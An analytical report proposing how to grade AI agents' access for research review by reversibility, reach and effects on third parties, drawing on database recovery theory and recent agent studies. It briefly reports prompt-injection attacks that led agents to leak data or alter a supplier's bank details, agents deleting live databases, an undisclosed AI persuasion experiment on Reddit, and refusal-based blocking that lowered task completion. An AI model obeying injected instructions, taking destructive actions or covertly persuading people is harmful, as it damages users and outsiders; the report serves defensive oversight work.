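# Grading what AI agents are allowed to do by reversibility, reach and effects on third parties

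## What is being graded, and for what purpose

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, whereas a chatbot only produces text for someone to read. Researchers increasingly study agents on real tasks, in which an agent browses live websites, posts in public forums, writes to strangers, spends money, or runs programs on other people's computers. Many of these experiments harm nobody, but some can cost people money, waste their time or mislead them, and those people may never learn that an experiment took place. Universities, companies and funders therefore need a way to decide which experiments an independent person should review before they start.

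One approach is to grade the access an agent receives by whether anyone can undo its effects, how many people they touch, and whether those people agreed to the risk. Experiments with high grades go to a reviewer, and those with low grades go ahead. No standard scale of this kind exists. About 140 experts at a workshop held by NIST, the US standards agency, produced several possible schemes for classifying agents' tools, including by function, access, risk and reliability. Reversibility was one question in the risk-based scheme.

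### The working vocabulary

In an invented example, a university team wants to know whether an agent can organise a neighbourhood concert. The team connects a language model to a mailbox, a web browser and a prepaid card, and tells it to find a hall and a band. The team is the *operator*, the person or group that runs the agent and sets its permissions. Each single use of a tool, such as one search, e-mail or payment, is a *tool call*. The kinds of action the set-up makes possible, such as writing to hall owners or paying a deposit, are the agent's *affordances*. A university rule that any agent able to pay or to write to outsiders needs approval first would be a *review trigger*. It applies before the experiment starts and determines only whether the experiment must go to a reviewer.

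Definitions elsewhere mostly match these. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) counts as an agent any AI system with tools that let it take actions, like running code or sending messages to other agents. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes affordances as the resources and opportunities for affecting the world that are available to an AI system. Two works use these terms differently. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, an "operator" is a user who stays in charge of the whole task while the agent helps on request. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) uses "affordances" for a system's components and design. What it calls "capabilities", such as executing code, are close to what this report calls affordances.

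An affordance is also different from a tool. Merlin Stein of the UK AI Security Institute points out in *How are AI agents used?* (2026) that ChatGPT can get into a user's Google Drive through a dedicated Drive tool, a browser with the user's login, or a code tool with the right access token. If a team removes the Drive tool but leaves the logged-in browser, the agent still has the affordance.

### Capability, autonomy and affordances

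An agent's capability, autonomy and affordances are separate properties, though people tend to talk as if a smarter agent were automatically more independent and more dangerous. Capability is what the model could do with any tool it might be given. Autonomy is how far the agent acts without asking. Affordances are what its current set-up lets it do.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* uses two imaginary agents to distinguish autonomy from the power to affect things. The first can call only a calculator, but it runs all day in the background, working through large volumes of sums unsupervised. It has a great deal of autonomy and almost no power to affect anything. The second has many tools and stops to ask its user for feedback. The essay's larger claim is that autonomy is a design decision, and that developers can set it without changing the model or its tools.

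Anthropic's usage data make that claim plausible. In Claude Code, its coding agent, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with every action approved automatically in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions the share is above 40%. Users make that change with a setting, so it needs neither a better model nor a new tool. (The experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns against 5%, so they seem to supervise differently and not simply less.)

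According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, but a benchmark score does not show whether an agent asks before it pays. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) avoids this problem by giving each system two levels, one for what it can do and one for how much autonomy the organisation allows it. Two deployed applications each received an autonomy level one step below the highest that their capability level would permit. These cases show that an organisation can set the levels separately, but two examples from the framework's own designers are weak evidence that the scheme reduces risk.

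For a review trigger, affordances matter most. An agent with no means of payment cannot pay, however capable it is. Stein similarly argues that whether a model's tendency to misbehave leads to accidental harm depends on its tools, and that the agents that deleted live databases could do so because they had tools for modifying databases. Operators can also list affordances in advance, at least roughly, whereas nobody can list everything a model is capable of. Capability and autonomy still matter, because a more capable model will find more uses for the same command line and a more autonomous one will get further before somebody stops it.

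### Six kinds of access

The grades in the later sections apply to these:

- Read-only browsing: the agent opens pages and searches, and submits nothing.
- Public posting: comments, reviews, wiki edits, anything that strangers can read.
- Sending messages: e-mails, direct messages or phone calls to particular people.
- Spending money: purchases, bank transfers, cryptocurrency payments.
- Running code on outside machines, meaning computers that the operator does not own.
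- Acting over long periods: the agent keeps going for days or weeks with no fresh start.

The sixth category, duration, differs from the other five because it has no effect by itself but makes each of them matter more. The categories also overlap. An agent with a browser logged in to a few accounts can post, send messages and spend money, so knowing that it has only a browser tells you little about what it can do.

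### What the trigger decides and what the reviewer decides

A trigger uses facts that the team can state before the agent acts. For example, the concert agent has a card with a fixed balance, can write to addresses outside the university, and will run for two weeks. For the experiments that the trigger picks out, the reviewer then weighs how likely harm is, what the study would teach, and whether a safer design would teach the same thing.

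The rule that triggers a review should not depend on a team's estimate of its own risk. The team has the strongest interest in a low estimate, and two teams with identical set-ups would be treated differently if one were more optimistic. Expected benefits should not affect the trigger either, since they may well justify approving an experiment but not skipping its review.

Some existing checks use a single fact to decide whether review is needed. *SREGym* (2026), a benchmark for agents that deal with failures in running computer systems, includes the checklist required by the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. It answers the ethics approval question with "not applicable" because the work involves no human subjects. The same question is harder to answer for the concert agent, because the hall owners who receive its e-mails never enrolled in a study. Facts about reversibility can be available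 just as early. *Revisable by Design* (2026) defines a task's "reversibility ratio", a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the task's tool configuration, so the operator can know it before the agent begins.

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that the European Union's AI Act fits agents poorly because it sorts high-risk systems in advance by intended use, while agents' risks often emerge in new contexts or when somebody grants them new affordances. I read this as an objection to sorting by intended use more than to sorting in advance. If the university team adds a phone line to the concert agent in the second week, the intended purpose is still a concert, but the affordances have changed, so a rule triggered by affordances would apply again.

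### Tool, call, configuration or experiment

A grade can apply to a tool, a single call, an agent's whole configuration or an experiment. A tool is a function such as e-mail, and a call is one use of it, such as sending a particular e-mail to a particular hall owner. The configuration includes the model, the tools, the permissions and login details, the network the agent can reach and the number of steps it takes unprompted. The experiment is the configuration plus where the team deploys it, the people it will interact with there, what they know about it and how long it runs.

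Tools are a tempting thing to grade, because somebody could grade each one once and publish the list. Stein's study, the largest attempt to sort them, covers tools that developers publish through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. An MCP server is a small program that provides one or more tools. Stein kept 19,388 of 73,338 candidate servers and found 177,436 distinct tools on them, in data from November 2024 to February 2026.

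A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then put each tool into one of three classes. Perception tools read data, such as ticket listings. Reasoning tools analyse data or concepts. Action tools directly change something outside the agent, for example by editing files, sending e-mails, transferring cryptocurrency or steering drones. Fourteen human validators each labelled 100 items and agreed with the model 81% of the time.

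Of the published tools, 36% are action tools. Weighted by use, which Stein estimated from downloads, their share rose from 27% to 65% over the sixteen months. Stein attributes the rise mainly to general-purpose tools that operate a browser or a whole computer. Download counts were available for only 3,854 of the servers, and Stein counted each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. The count leaves out remotely hosted servers and cached copies. Thirteen servers account for 79% of downloads from NPM, one of the two software registries in the data, so a few misclassified servers could shift the result. The 65% is therefore a share of the tools people installed, and is a poor measure of how often agents used them. That is almost an advantage for review, since an installed tool is a capability somebody has given an agent.

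The starting figure is 24% in the UK AI Security Institute's blog post, *How are AI Agents used?*, but 27% in the full paper and in the abstract on the institute's research page. Both versions end at 65%. The blog post stops in January 2026, with over 1,200 servers able to make payments and 55% of new servers built with AI help. The paper gives 1,578 and 62% for February. The most likely explanation is that the blog post draws on an earlier run of the analysis, though neither publication states this. The paper's 27% is the safer figure to cite.

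The three classes are too coarse to serve as a trigger for review. Saving a private file and wiring money to a stranger both count as "action". Stein suggests that later work might separate actions by duration, reversibility and consequence. But even with finer classes, the tool would be the wrong unit to grade, because agents do so much of their work through a few tools. SyFI TraceLab, a University of Washington project that records what coding agents do, found that three tools account for about 85% of calls, both for Claude and for OpenAI's Codex. The most used tool in each case runs commands on a computer, so it can list the contents of a folder or wipe a server. Grading it by its worst use would send every coding experiment to review, while grading it by its typical use would miss the cases the rule is meant to catch.

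Single tool calls can be graded much more precisely. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) grade calls by reversibility, taking into account the call's arguments, the environment, and whose authority the agent acts under. One browser tool in their collection appears only to search a page, but it has an option that writes the result to a file. Anthropic took a random sample of 998,481 calls from its public API and had Claude rate them. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as those that sent an e-mail to a customer.

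The 0.8% figure is reassuring about individual calls but much less informative about whole experiments. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, a run of 500 calls would contain four, but they are not spread evenly. Anthropic could not link the calls into sessions, and could not always tell whether an action was real or simulated. A replay by Waghmare and Sufi suggests that the sequence of actions matters. They took 29 recorded runs in which an attack on the agent had succeeded and they could identify the action responsible. A rule that separated reading from writing would have required approval for that action in 18 of the runs. A rule that also tracked what the agent had already read would have required it in all 29. The 11 extra cases all came from treating a visit to a web page as a way for data to leak out. The sample is small, selected and from one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the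 mechanism is easy to see, because opening a page is harmless until the agent has private data that the visit could leak.

### Why the trigger needs the last two

A trigger applies before an agent makes its first call, when only its configuration and plan exist, so this report proposes grading those. Approval prompts, which pause an agent at a single call, do a different job.

A command line can be graded by its configuration, which affects how much damage it can do. On an isolated machine with no network connection or saved passwords, a command line can damage only what the operator put there. With internet access and the operator's login details, the same tool can affect strangers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly defines an agent's "action space" as its tools together with its permissions and the systems it can communicate with.

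Grading an agent's tools or individual calls can miss a problem in the plan behind them. In a field experiment on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of their opinions, AI accounts joined live discussions without disclosing that they were AI. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), which analyses the comments, reports that the experiment had no authorisation and stopped after objections from moderators, users and the platform's administrators. A grade for the tool would cover only the ability to post comments, and a grade for one call would cover only a comment in a forum made for arguing. The problem was the plan to try persuasion on people who did not know they were talking to a machine, and the researchers knew that plan before the first comment went up.

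Measurements of tools and calls still help show what a configuration could do. Waghmare and Sufi classify each call by its most serious effect, and put any call they don't recognise in the most serious class. Applying that rule to a whole configuration is a proposal they have not tested, and it will overstate the risk of agents that never use their most dangerous tool. A team that objects to the grade can remove that tool.

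## Reversibility: when an action can be undone

Reversibility is the first of the three criteria. Almost every program has an undo command, so it is tempting to assume that an operator can take back most of what an agent does. Waghmare and Sufi set a stricter standard. They count an action as exactly restorable only if three conditions hold:

- Somebody recorded the earlier state in full, either in a version history that is open to the operator or in a copy made before the agent acted.
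- The operator already has the authority to write that state back, and needs nobody else's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An audit log can meet the recording condition but fail the other two. If the concert agent overwrites an entry in a hall's online calendar, the calendar's history may still hold the old entry, but only the hall's staff can restore it, and another band may already have seen the new one.

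A change can also meet the condition about outsiders at first and fail it later. Suppose the agent puts the wrong date in a planning document that the band can read. Five minutes later the team can restore the old version without harm, but after an hour the drummer has read the wrong date and turned down another job. A review trigger therefore has to depend on whether outsiders could see a change before the team would notice the mistake.

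### The five classes

Waghmare and Sufi sort tool calls into five classes. They assume that each call does what the agent asked, so a broken tool is a separate problem. The examples below come from their registry of tools for Git, which programmers use to track a project's history, and for SQLite, a small database program.

| Class | Recovery test | Example | Suggested default |
|---|---|---|---|
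| R0, no effect | Nothing changes outside the agent, within a stated boundary | Reading the changes that are ready for the next Git snapshot | Act |
| R1, restorable | All three conditions above hold | Saving a snapshot (a "commit") in Git | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further step reaches a state the operator accepts as equivalent, at a bounded and knowable cost | Creating a table in SQLite | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
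| R3, hard to recover | Recovery takes a human, an outside process or unbounded effort; the class also covers changes to access, passwords, availability or physical things | Clearing the list of changes that Git will put in the next snapshot | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Disclosure, unrecoverable destruction, or another effect that nobody can recall or compensate | Running a command that changes data in SQLite | Act only with explicit approval |

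The line between R1 and R2 can be very fine. Deleting a newly created SQLite table usually returns the database to its earlier state, but if the table numbered its rows automatically, SQLite leaves behind a small, empty bookkeeping table. Creating a table is R2 because deleting it doesn't always restore the database exactly, even though most people would never notice the difference.

The registry puts 333 of its 536 tools in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. Of the 203 tools that change something, more than half are irreversible and only 49 are restorable or compensable. These labels are drafts, and a reviewer working with AI suggestions agreed with only about half of those he rated. The figures count tools, not calls, so they don't conflict with Anthropic's finding that under 1% of calls appeared irreversible.

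R3 is an awkward class because, as Waghmare and Sufi concede, it combines recoveries that need a human with every change to access or availability, however easy the repair. For deciding which actions trigger review, a sensible but untested rule is to count an R3 action as irreversible unless the team can state the cost of recovery in advance and whoever must carry out the recovery has agreed to do so. If both conditions are met, the action is compensable.

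### Restoring and compensating

The distinction between restoring and compensating is much older than AI agents. Database engineers had to work out how to undo a change in a system that other people were using at the same time. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) separates actions that a system can undo from "real" actions, such as dispensing cash, which nobody can undo. Gray illustrates the difference with Theseus, who could retrace his steps out of the Labyrinth by following a string but could not undo killing the Minotaur.

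For errors that had already become final, Gray pointed to bookkeepers, who never change a wrong entry but add another to correct it, which Gray calls a compensating entry. If a company has underpaid someone, it makes a second payment and leaves the first on record.

*Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) applied this to long jobs, which hold on to parts of a database and keep other work waiting. It proposes splitting each job into a sequence of smaller transactions, called a saga, and letting other work run in between. Either every step finishes, or the system runs compensating transactions to amend the steps that did. In an easy case, such as a travel booking, the system cancels the flight it has already reserved if the hotel has no rooms.

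Compensation can leave other people worse off even when it works as designed. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, give the example of a flight with 100 seats, 95 of them taken. One customer reserves the last five, and the system rejects a second customer who wants three. The first customer then cancels, which returns the number of reserved seats to 95. The second customer still has no seats, but would have had them if the first had never booked. Korth and colleagues call this result intuitively acceptable, and for an airline it probably is. Their rules also require compensation to amount to a plain undo when nobody has read the change in the meantime, which is close to Waghmare and Sufi's condition about outsiders.

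*Revisable by Design* credits the saga pattern and adapts it to agents, sorting actions into four classes. Idempotent actions leave the world unchanged, reversible actions have an exact inverse, compensable actions have a follow-up that leaves things acceptable, and irreversible actions have neither, or have a remedy that costs too much. Its definition of "reversible" is looser than Waghmare and Sufi's because it requires only that an inverse exist. Creating a file counts as reversible because the agent can delete it. The same action would not meet Waghmare and Sufi's conditions if the file was in a public folder and a stranger downloaded it.

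The paper's main theoretical result is that once an agent has taken a compensable action that conflicts with what the user now wants, somebody must bear the burden of compensating for it, however well the agent plans. If the action was irreversible, nobody can fully satisfy the new request. The result is close to a restatement of the definitions, since the proof follows directly from them, but it has a practical use. A better model cannot reduce these losses after the fact, whereas a better set-up can avoid them, for example by adding a cancel function or leaving the irreversible step until last.

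The paper's "reversibility ratio", the share of an agent's available tools that are idempotent or reversible, is less useful for review, because an agent with 19 harmless tools and one that can empty a bank account scores 0.95. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by scoring a sequence of actions by its weakest step. Its system looks for a way to undo each action before the agent takes it. An exact inverse scores highest, and a compensation loses points for drawbacks such as a cancellation fee. An irreversible step scores zero, and so does any sequence that contains one. The scores depend on a hand-written list of which tools undo which others, and Kang and colleagues describe the resulting recovery path as a hypothesis, not a proof that recovery will succeed.

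Waghmare and Sufi let the person on whose authority the agent acts decide whether a compensation is good enough, while *Revisable by Design* goes by the user's new instructions. Either approach works for the user's own files. But if the concert agent books a hall and cancels a day later for a small fee, the team may be satisfied, while a choir that the hall turned away in the meantime has received nothing. An operator can fairly call an action compensable only if the compensation reaches everyone the action harmed.

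### Recovery experiments

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether particular undo methods work. In their file tests, a program edited a text file to simulate an agent's change, and in some cases a second edit followed, representing a colleague's later work. They then tried three ways to recover. The simplest restored a saved copy of the whole file. A more cautious method restored the copy only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit. The third, a three-way merge, compared the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version, and tried to remove only the agent's change.

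| After the agent's edit | Put back the saved copy | Put it back only if the file is unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file | Restores the original, 4 of 4 | Restores the original, 4 of 4 | Restores the original, 4 of 4 |
| A colleague edits another paragraph | Erases the colleague's work, 4 of 4 | Stops and leaves the file alone, 4 of 4 | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the colleague's, 4 of 4 |
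| A colleague edits the same line | Erases the colleague's work, 4 of 4 | Stops and leaves the file alone, 4 of 4 | Stops and leaves the file alone, 4 of 4 |

In a further set of cases with no saved copy, the system treated the edit as R4 and withheld it every time. The four files differed only in their characters and line endings, so "4 of 4" shows that the result repeats but does not measure how often colleagues edit the same file in practice.

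Waghmare and Sufi tested Git's documented method for undoing a commit, a command called a soft reset. It worked in both ordinary cases. They then tried it during a merge, when a programmer is halfway through joining two lines of work. The files came back, but three markers that record the unfinished merge did not. Somebody who checked only the files would think the undo had worked. The registry had labelled commits R1, but with this undo the label holds only when no merge is in progress. A different recovery method might still bring the markers back.

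Another Git test failed in a more worrying way. After the agent's commit, a colleague made one too. The undo command steps back by one commit, so in both cases it removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. The colleague's file was still on disk but no longer in the project's current history. A check prevented this by blocking the undo unless the agent's commit was still the latest.

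In the clearest case, the agent created a table in SQLite, someone else added a row to it, and the undo deleted the table. The database then matched its starting state exactly, but the other person's row was gone. A test that compared the database before and after would have scored this as a perfect recovery.

If other people have worked since the agent's mistake, a recovery should therefore remove the mistake and keep their work, rather than return everything to the starting state. Waghmare and Sufi argue for measuring the two separately. Undoing an action also becomes riskier over time, because there is more later work to destroy. This matters most for agents that run for days, where a team may discover on Friday what the agent did on Monday. Similar reasoning applies to an agent's own work. In simulated tasks in *Revisable by Design*, an agent that rolled back only as far as its earliest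 conflicting action discarded 0.78 steps on average, while one that restarted from scratch discarded 11.41. The quality of the results was about the same.

Closing a browser tab can be harmless or destroy an hour of somebody's writing, depending on how the website's programmer built the form, a detail that no list of tools includes. In the browser tests, Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into web forms, closed the tab, and tried to get the text back in Chromium (the open-source browser behind Chrome), Firefox and Safari. If the page saved its text locally after every keystroke, the full draft came back in all three. If the page saved nothing, reopening the closed tab restored the text in an ordinary text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, while a box with formatting tools, of the kind many e-mail and blogging sites use, was empty in all three. They drove Safari through its normal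 desktop interface and the other two by automation, so the difference between Safari and the others may not be due to the browser itself.

A team that claims its agent's actions are restorable should therefore show that it has tested recovery under realistic conditions, including when someone else has since made changes. Public documentation will rarely be enough to tell whether recovery works. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, reviewed 63 public papers and documents about agent systems and found tool controls clearly visible in 40 and a means of recovery in only 2. They chose sources with plenty of technical detail, so the sample is not representative, and some systems may have recovery methods that are not publicly documented. Interfaces can also mislead a person into approving a risky step by making it seem reversible. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for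 agents that operate ordinary software through the screen, requires the undo dialog to preview which steps it would restore and to mark the effects it cannot undo.

### Deleting a message after someone has read it

A person who has read a message still knows what it said after the sender deletes it, and may have forwarded it, replied to it or changed their plans. For this reason, Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even when the sender can delete the message from the recipient's screen. Their rules let an operator lower the class of some other actions by saving a copy first, but never the class of a disclosure.

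*Revisable by Design* classifies a sent e-mail as compensable, because the agent can send a correction. Both classifications are right about some e-mails. If the concert agent tells a hall owner that the concert is on Friday when it is on Saturday, a correction mostly repairs the damage, provided the owner reads it before acting on the first message. If the agent mentions what a rival hall offered to charge, a correction will not help. The same trigger has to cover both cases before anyone knows what the agent will write, so R4 is the safer default for any agent that can write freely to outsiders.

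Side effects are harder to classify. Suppose the agent adds an event to a shared calendar, which automatically e-mails an invitation to the hall owner. Waghmare and Sufi would grade this by whether the team can remove the event, and they acknowledge that a reviewer who counted the notification might choose a higher class. Counting it makes more sense when deciding whether an action needs review, because removing the event doesn't undo the e-mail and may well send another.

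The timing of approval matters for the same reason. Shi and DiFranzo point out that a checkpoint after a payment or a message delivery "records consent too late". An operator who inspects a private file after the agent has changed it can still undo the change, but inspecting a sent message can only prevent the next one.

### The argument from option value

Economists have a general argument for taking more care before irreversible decisions. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how much people will come to value it. A society that waits can still build later, but one that builds can't go back if it learns that the wilderness was worth more. A simple comparison of expected benefits therefore makes building now look better than it is, because it leaves out the lost chance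 to decide with better information. This is true even for a decision-maker who doesn't mind risk and cares only about averages.

Claude Henry published a similar argument in the same year. The OECD, which advises mostly wealthy governments on economic policy, uses "quasi-option value" to mean the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. This value arises only if the outcome is uncertain, the commitment is irreversible and there is a chance to learn more.

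A review delays an action, which leaves more time for new information to arrive. If the action is irreversible, that information can prevent harm only before the agent acts. With a restorable action, the team can let the agent go ahead, see what happens and undo it, which is often an easier way to learn the result than asking a reviewer to predict it. This is a reason to spend limited reviewing time on irreversible actions first.

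The opportunity to learn is the condition that reviews most easily fail to meet. If a committee knows less about agents than the team does and reads only the team's two-page plan, the delay produces no new information. A reviewer who can request a trial run on a test mailbox, or read the agent's first ten drafts, can learn something new.

Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some of the original argument's conclusions need changing when development is a matter of degree instead of all or nothing. Experiments with agents are usually a matter of degree. The concert agent can write to five hall owners before it writes to five hundred. Each of the five e-mails is irreversible, but together they are a low-risk way to find out what the other 495 owners would do, so starting small can do part of a reviewer's job.

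### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers in arbitrary units, that an action gains 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 50 with probability 0.1. A review uses 1 unit and stops 80% of the bad cases, so it cuts the probability of the loss from 0.1 to 0.02.

If the loss is permanent, the expected value without review is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. With review it is 0.9 × 10 − 0.02 × 50 − 1 = 7, so the review is well worth it.

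Now suppose the team can undo the bad outcome for 2. Without review, the expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 2 = 8.8. With review, it is 0.9 × 10 − 0.02 × 2 − 1 = 7.96. The review has the same success rate as before, but it now lowers the expected value. Even a reviewer who caught every mistake would avoid an expected loss of only 0.2, which is less than the 1 subtracted for the review.

In general, a review is worth doing when *p* × *s* × *L* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the probability of a bad outcome, *s* is the share of bad outcomes that the review stops, *L* is the loss that remains after the best available recovery, and *c* is the cost of the review. With the numbers above, *L* has to exceed 12.5. The remaining loss from a compensable action can easily exceed that, so compensable actions should not be exempt from review when the compensation is expensive.

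The answer could change if either of two assumptions in the example is wrong. The first is that the team notices every reversible mistake in time. If the mistakes it misses become permanent losses of 50, review is worthwhile again once the team catches fewer than about 78% of reversible mistakes. The second is that the reviewer never blocks a good action. In the permanent case, a reviewer who blocked more than a third of the good actions would leave the team worse off than no review.

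A team rarely knows *p*, the probability that the agent goes wrong, before the experiment. Reversibility helps because it limits the loss, *L*. If the team has tested the recovery and will notice mistakes, *L* stays small however often the agent goes wrong, so nobody needs to agree on *p*. An irreversible action has no such limit, and the loss could be almost nothing or very large.

### Objections

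A reversibility grade has to state which effects count, because every action has some effect that can't be undone. Even opening a web page takes time, uses electricity and leaves a line in a server's log. If all of that counted, every experiment would go to review and the grade would be useless. *Revisable by Design* leaves out the time and computing an agent uses, because nobody can recover them. Waghmare and Sufi's Git tests compare the project's files, its latest commit and any merge in progress, and ignore some internal records and timestamps. These choices are reasonable, but a team could leave out effects that outsiders care about. Reviewers should be able to see the list of effects that count, and it should include anything an outsider would notice.

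Reversibility is also a poor guide to how bad an effect is. A polite e-mail to the wrong hall owner is irreversible but wastes only ten seconds of their time. If the agent pays a hall £40,000 instead of £400, the hall may refund it all, but the university could be short of money for a month and miss other payments. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that reversibility is no replacement for judging severity, because a compensable action can do serious harm before the compensation arrives. In the formula above, a trivial e-mail has a tiny *L*, so it isn't worth reviewing. The argument for reviewing irreversible actions first therefore applies only to actions of roughly equal severity. Severity and reversibility need separate grades, because a merged grade would hide the difference between the e-mail and the payment.

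Refusing to act can also be irreversible. If the hall has one free Saturday and the review takes three weeks, the concert may never happen. Arrow and Fisher's argument assumes that waiting keeps the choice open and acting closes it. When waiting also closes it, a team has to compare two irreversible options. In the worked example, with a permanent loss, review is still the better choice unless the delay is more than 37.5% likely to lose the opportunity. The threshold is lower if inaction itself does harm, as when patients can't make appointments until an agent repairs a hospital's booking system.

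Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, scoring task completion from 0 to 1. The system refused any change that scored below 0.8 for reversibility. On the airline tasks, four of the six models improved by 0.11 to 0.18, while the two strongest did worse. On the shop tasks, five of the six did worse, and the biggest drop was from 0.455 to 0.213. Overall, scores rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and task type. The scores leave out any harm that the refusals prevented, and the system refused outright where a human reviewer could have approved the change. Still, the results show that blocking every irreversible action often lowers task completion, especially for capable agents.

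Waiting does little harm to most research, because a study that could run this week could usually run next month. The main exception is experiments on live events, such as a study of how agents respond to real computer outages. A team can deal with most of that problem by asking for approval of the plan, tools and limits before any outage begins.

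## Reach: how many people, how fast and for how long

An e-mail from the concert agent to the wrong hall owner wastes about ten seconds of the owner's time. If the agent sends the same e-mail to 20,000 people, each loses ten seconds, but together they lose more than two days. The two errors are equally reversible and equally severe, where severity means how bad the harm is for each person affected. They differ in *reach*, the number of people an agent's actions can affect before someone stops it.

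Reach and severity need separate grades because either can be high without the other. An agent that reveals a job applicant's illness to an employer affects one person, but she may not get the job because of it. The definition of reach uses the word "can" because the grade has to cover whatever the set-up allows. If nothing stops an agent from writing to five thousand people, it should not get a low grade because its team expects it to write to five.

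### Who counts

An agent can affect people in three ways:

- Direct recipients are the people it contacts, such as the hall owners who get its e-mails. A team can count them beforehand or fix a maximum.
- People exposed to a public item come across a post, a review or a wiki edit. The team decides whether the item goes up but has little control over how many people read it.
- Other people hear of it because someone passes it on, as when a neighbour forwards the concert announcement to a group chat. The team may never learn who they are.

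Sharing can affect reach more than everything else. If each person who sees an item passes it on to *m* new people on average, one original reader leads to 1 + *m* + *m*² + … readers. When *m* is below 1, this sum equals 1/(1 − *m*), so the audience doubles if *m* is 0.5 and grows tenfold if *m* is 0.9. When *m* is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and the item spreads until it runs out of new people or somebody intervenes.

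Nobody knows *m* before posting, but the forum's membership is a rough estimate of a public post's reach. This estimate will usually be too high, because most members won't read the post, but occasionally it will be far too low. Whether these people agreed to take part is a separate criterion.

### A simple model

For direct recipients, a team can estimate reach by multiplying four numbers:

people reached = actions per hour × people per action × copies of the agent × hours until detection

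Suppose a team runs ten copies of an agent, and each copy messages 30 different people an hour, with no overlap between copies. If somebody notices a problem after two hours, the agents have reached 30 × 10 × 2 = 600 people. If nobody notices for three days, they have reached 21,600.

The table below shows how the total changes if the team limits the messages.

| Set-up, with ten copies | Detected after two hours | Detected after three days |
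|---|---|---|
| 30 messages an hour from each copy | 600 | 21,600 |
| 3 messages an hour from each copy | 60 | 2,160 |
| 30 messages an hour from each copy, but no more than 200 in total | 200 | 200 |

The agents keep their mailbox in every row, so a team can lower the grade without taking the tool away. How much the grade falls depends on the scale, and I propose five levels: up to 10 people, up to 100, up to 1,000, up to 10,000, and more than 10,000. Factor-of-ten steps are coarse, but the inputs are guesses, and finer steps would have teams arguing over whether the agent reaches 400 people or 500. On this scale, the original set-up, left alone for three days, is at the top level. The rate cap lowers it by one level, and the cap plus detection within two hours lowers it by three levels in total.

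The hours until detection are the easiest number to get wrong. A team that checks on its agents every few hours during the week may not check at all from five o'clock on Friday until nine on Monday. In those 64 hours, the ten uncapped copies could reach 19,200 people. The estimate should therefore use the longest gap between checks, plus the time it takes to stop the agents after someone notices.

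In some ways the model overestimates reach, because it counts every message as harmful from the first hour and as going to somebody new. Ten copies with the same list of 40 hall owners can reach only 40 people, however many e-mails they send. An enforced list of recipients therefore works as a cap on reach. The model underestimates reach if the agents also post in public or if the number of copies can grow.

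Unlike a cap on the rate, a cap on the total works even if nobody is watching. *Bounded Agents* (2026), a security design for agents that delegate work to other agents, gives each agent a total budget. Every resource has a score between 0 and 1 for the damage it could contribute. The system deducts from the agent's budget before each action, and the agent can use only resources whose score fits within what remains. A sub-agent never gets more access than the agent above it, so an attacker who takes over a sub-agent can do only the damage that its permissions and budget allow. The limit's reliability depends on how accurate the scores are, and the organisation sets them when it deploys the system.

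Caps also slow down harmless messages. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes layers of limits, from an isolated process through file and network restrictions to rate limits and spending caps, and notes that tighter limits make the agent less capable. It recommends the tightest set that still lets the agent finish its task. For an experiment, those limits are often quite tight, since a study that needs 200 replies doesn't need an agent that can write to 20,000 people.

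### Why "blast radius" is a different measure

Software engineers use the term "blast radius" for how far the damage from a failure spreads. The idea is similar to reach, but people who measure blast radius count different things.

*TRUSTFALL*, one developer's proof of concept for testing agents in simulated businesses, comes closest to a headcount. It counts the distinct entities affected by the chain of events that an attacker's tool call sets off. In one run, an agent changed a supplier's bank details and the count was 1, because the simulator's default settings produced no further events. In a real company, payments might have gone to the wrong account until someone noticed. The count therefore depends heavily on how far the simulation follows the consequences.

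*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) covers agents that repair the services behind a website. Before a repair, its system finds every service that depends, within a set number of steps, on the one the agent wants to change. For each service, it multiplies the share of traffic by the estimated probability that the repair will degrade it, and adds up the results to get the repair's blast radius. If a repair has a 50% chance of degrading a shop with a 0.6 share of traffic and a 90% chance of degrading a newsletter with a 0.05 share, the blast radius is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.345.

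This includes people whom the agent never contacts, which a count of messages misses. But the system then labels the score low, medium or high by its rank among 50 past incidents, with cut-offs at the 33rd and 66th percentiles. If all 50 incidents were serious, a third of them would still count as low. A trigger needs fixed levels, so that an organisation with a bad record does not get a lenient scale.

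*What Can One Bad Tool Call Destroy?* introduces DamageFlow, a benchmark that measures the damage an agent does when an attacker manipulates it, for example by hiding instructions in a document it reads. Its Blast Radius Score combines the sensitivity of the resource, the impact of the action, how far the effect spreads, and the cost of recovery. In a pilot with 80 scenarios, two agents fell for the same 20% of attacks, but one agent's score was 89 times the other's.

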